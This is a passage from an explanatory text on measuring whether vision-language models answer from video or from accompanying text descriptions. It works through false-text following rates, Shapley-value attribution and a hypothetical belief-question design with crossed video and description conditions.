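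MoGround has no questions that need both the video and the text. Its filter would reject the MuMA-ToM question about Kevin and the magazine, because answering it requires both the conversation and the outcome of the search. The filter would also reject any question whose decisive event the checking model failed to detect, and such events may be common in video. MoGround's test captions are irrelevant rather than false, so the distraction rate doesn't measure how often a model accepts a false statement.

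### The rate of following false text

To test whether a model's answer comes from the video or the description, an experimenter can keep the video the same and change the description so that it supports a wrong answer. The result depends heavily on which questions the experimenter counts. For example, Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted the problems that a model solved when the image and text agreed, but a model could have solved some of those from the text alone, without being able to read the image.

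It is better to count only questions the model answers correctly from the video alone:

$$
F = \frac{\text{right from video alone, then gives the false text's answer}}{\text{right from video alone}}
$$

Continuing the example of 200 questions, the model got 122 right from the video. The experimenter adds a false description to each, with these results:

| Answer with the false description | 122 right from video alone | 78 wrong from video alone |
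|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 |
| The false text's answer | 30 | 45 |
| Another wrong answer | 12 | 13 |

*F* is 30 out of 122, or 25%. Over all 200 questions, the model gave the false text's answer 75 times, or 38%. The higher figure also includes questions where the model had missed the evidence, not just those where it followed the text over evidence it had picked up.

*F* also needs a baseline, since even irrelevant text can change answers. Suppose that 6 of the 122 answers change to the same wrong option when the model gets a description of the same length that doesn't mention the disputed fact. The false statement then accounts for about 24 of the 30 answers, or 20% of the questions. The 12 answers that match neither source are worth reporting separately, because a conflict can cause errors even when the model doesn't follow the text.

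A low *F* can be misleading if a model answers few questions correctly from the video alone. If it gets only 10 of 200 right and follows the false text on one of those 10, *F* is 10%, but the model is unreliable. Experimenters should therefore report the video-only score as well.

### Dividing the credit between frames and words

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used Shapley values, which come from game theory. Shapley values divide the result of a joint effort among the players by considering every order in which they could have joined:

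$$
\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{P} \left[ r(P_i \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i) \right]
$$

There are *n* players, and *P* runs over all their possible orders. *P*ᵢ is the set of players that come before player *i*, and *r* is the result a set of players achieves. A player's value is therefore its average contribution when it joins.

Suppose the players are a video and a description, and *r* is the score a model gives the right answer. The score is 0 with neither source, 1 with only the description, 2 with only the video and 5 with both. The video adds 2 if it is included first and 4 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The description adds 1 or 3, so its Shapley value is 2, and the two values sum to the full score of 5.

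The experiment treated each video frame and each word of the question and answer options as a separate input. To remove an input, the researchers replaced the frame with a black image or the word with blank space. They couldn't try every order of adding inputs, so they estimated each input's contribution to the answer from 5,000 combinations. They tested six open models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four video benchmarks.

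Two measures summarise the results. A source's modality contribution is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of its parts, divided by the total for all sources. Its per-feature contribution uses the average value per frame or word instead of the sum. The two can differ greatly. If 180 frames have an absolute value of 0.01 each, 20 question words 0.05 each and 40 answer words 0.06 each, the video's modality contribution is 1.8 out of 5.2, or 35%, but its per-feature contribution is 0.01 out of 0.12, or 8%.

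On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, the video contributed 15% for LLaVA-Video and 30% for VideoLLaMA3, while the answer options contributed 70% and 56%. Removing the question raised LLaVA-Video's accuracy from 72% to 76%, so the model seems to have matched the options to the video without needing the question. Removing the video lowered its accuracy to 46%.

Pollard and Wray also added wrong options taken from other questions. As the number of options grew, the video and question contributed more and the answers contributed less. The figures therefore depend on the set of questions as well as the model.

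The text in this experiment was the question and answer options, without a description. A description could be added as a fourth group, but the method would still have weaknesses as a test of text reliance. One is that it measures contributions as absolute values, so a frame that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts as much as one that helps.

When an accurate description repeats the video, Shapley values also can't show whether a model used both. Suppose either source alone gives the right answer a score of 4, and both together also give it 4. The source added first contributes 4 and the second contributes nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 2. A model that ignores the video whenever it has a description would produce the same numbers as a model that checks each source against the other. The two models would behave differently only if the description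 were false.

### Belief tests with altered descriptions

No one appears to have published a belief test that deliberately removes details from a video's description or falsifies it, though such a test could be easy to miss outside the preprint archives. MuMA-ToM, by Shi and colleagues, comes closest because its text leaves out part of each event by design. But it doesn't compare this text with a complete version, so we can't tell from its results how much the omissions changed a model's answers.

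*MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether a model knows when a character should revise a belief and when a new cue is irrelevant. But it describes sights, sounds and other sensations in text, so it has no video for the text to contradict.

*CARD* (2026) varies what happened separately from what a character could perceive. In its grid world, a character holds a lever that controls a gate, and may be too far away to see whether a traveller has crossed. When asked what the character believed, four vision-language models tended to answer according to what had happened, but their answers about what the character knew followed what the character could see. A model may therefore report the true state of the scene as the person's belief, which is worth testing for.

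### A crossed design for belief questions

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. Maria puts her keys in a drawer, and Tom later moves them to a bowl. In one video Maria watches him, and in the other she is upstairs. Each video comes with one of three descriptions:

- Accurate: the text states that Tom moved the keys to the bowl, and whether Maria was there.
- Silent: the text mentions that Maria put the keys in the drawer, but nothing about the move or where she was at the time.
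- False: the text states that Tom moved the keys to a coat pocket in front of Maria.

The question is always where Maria thinks the keys are. The options are the drawer, the bowl, the coat pocket and a cupboard. Neither the video nor the description presents the cupboard as a place for the keys, so how often a model chooses it roughly indicates how often it answers at random.

| Video | Description | Uses the video | Follows the text | Reports the true place |
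|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria watches | Accurate | Bowl | Bowl | Bowl |
| Maria watches | Silent | Bowl | Drawer | Bowl |
| Maria watches | False | Bowl | Coat pocket | Bowl |
| Maria is away | Accurate | Drawer | Drawer | Bowl |
| Maria is away | Silent | Drawer | Drawer | Bowl |
| Maria is away | False | Drawer | Coat pocket | Bowl |

The three models give three different answers only in the last row. When Maria watches, her belief matches reality, so a model that uses the video and one that reports the true place give the same answer with any description. The silent and false descriptions in those rows still identify the model that follows the text. When Maria is away, even an accurate description identifies the model that reports the true place.

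Average accuracy would be nearly useless here because the model that follows the text, the one that reports the true place, and one that always names the drawer each get three of the six rows right. Paired scoring, as in GridToM, works much better. If a model must be right about both videos with the same type of description, the one that uses the video gets all three pairs, the one that follows the text gets only the pair with accurate descriptions, and the other two get none.

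Real models will mix these strategies. A model might take the false claim that Maria watched from the description but the keys' location, the bowl, from the video. In the last row it would answer "bowl", as would a model that reports the true place. With the accurate description of the same video, the mixed model would answer "drawer", while the other would still answer "bowl". A method with BIP-ALM's text-priority rule should answer "bowl" when Maria watches and the text is silent, and "coat pocket" when the text is false.

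The experimenter should first ask the belief question with each video and no description, check that the sampled frames show Tom moving the keys and where Maria is, and calculate *F* only from the videos for which the model answered correctly. It would also help to ask, in a separate prompt, where the keys are and whether Maria saw Tom move them.

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows why the prompts should be separate. In its pictures, a partition hides the largest block on a table from a person called the director, who asks the model to move "the largest block". The right choice is the largest block the director can see. Six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when they were first asked which blocks the director could see, although they mostly answered that question correctly.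 First asking how many blocks there were had at most a small effect on the five GPT models tested this way. Asking whether Maria saw the move could similarly change a model's answer about her belief, in either direction.

### Which source has authority?

A model that answers "coat pocket", as the description says, may be behaving reasonably. Suppose descriptions are right 99% of the time, and the model reads the relevant part of a video correctly 90% of the time. Assuming independent errors, the description is right and the model's reading of the video is wrong in 9.9% of cases (0.99 × 0.10). The reverse happens in 0.9% (0.01 × 0.90). When exactly one of the two is wrong, the description is right 11 times out of 12.

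If an experimenter makes half of the descriptions false, the same calculation favours the video 9 times out of 10. But the model can't infer this proportion from a single question, so marking "coat pocket" as an error would penalise it for answering as if the experiment resembled ordinary use.

This objection applies only to the false descriptions. When the video shows Maria watching and the description omits this, the two don't conflict, as long as the description doesn't read like a complete account. "Drawer" is then the wrong answer even if the text is perfectly reliable. This condition is the fairest test of whether a model uses the video because it requires no rule about which source to trust.

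One remedy for the false descriptions is to specify in the prompt which source to go by. For example, the experimenter could explain that someone wrote the description from memory and that the video is correct wherever the two differ, so "coat pocket" would clearly be a wrong answer.

Telling models to answer from the video makes the test fairer, but it may not improve their answers much. When Zhou and colleagues told models that the caption might be irrelevant and that they should judge from the image, the average distraction rate rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.3%. Asking them to reason step by step raised it to 12.0%. Fine-tuning the models on visual questions with misleading captions reduced it to 3.7%.

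A clear instruction worked much better in the experiment with the blocks. Once the prompt stated that the director didn't know about the hidden block and could only mean blocks in view, fewer than 1% of replies reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. The earlier errors apparently came from ambiguity in the request. An instruction may help most when a model has the information but the request is unclear. If a model still follows the text after the prompt clearly states that the video is correct, ambiguity about which source to use is a less plausible explanation.

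An experimenter can also reverse the rule and ask what Maria would think if the description were correct. A model that answers "drawer" when told to go by the video and "coat pocket" when told to go by the description can distinguish the two sources. If it answers "coat pocket" both times, it is either relying on the text or ignoring the instruction. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach with still images, pairing a photograph of people on a train with a caption about a yellow bus and asking the model to report one or the other.

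The other remedy is to accept "the sources disagree" as an answer, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat as the ideal response to a conflict. This answer should count as correct only when the description is false. A description that just leaves something out doesn't contradict the video, and if the answer were always accepted, a model that reported a conflict every time would score well. A model that reports a conflict for 80% of false descriptions may also report one for 30% of accurate descriptions, so a test should report both rates.

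Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried having a model answer once from the image and once from the text, then compare the two answers. This can miss a conflict when the question is about a belief. If Maria was upstairs and didn't see where Tom put the keys, a false statement about where he put them doesn't change the answer about where she thinks they are. To detect the conflict, the model has to compare the keys' location in the image with their location in the text.
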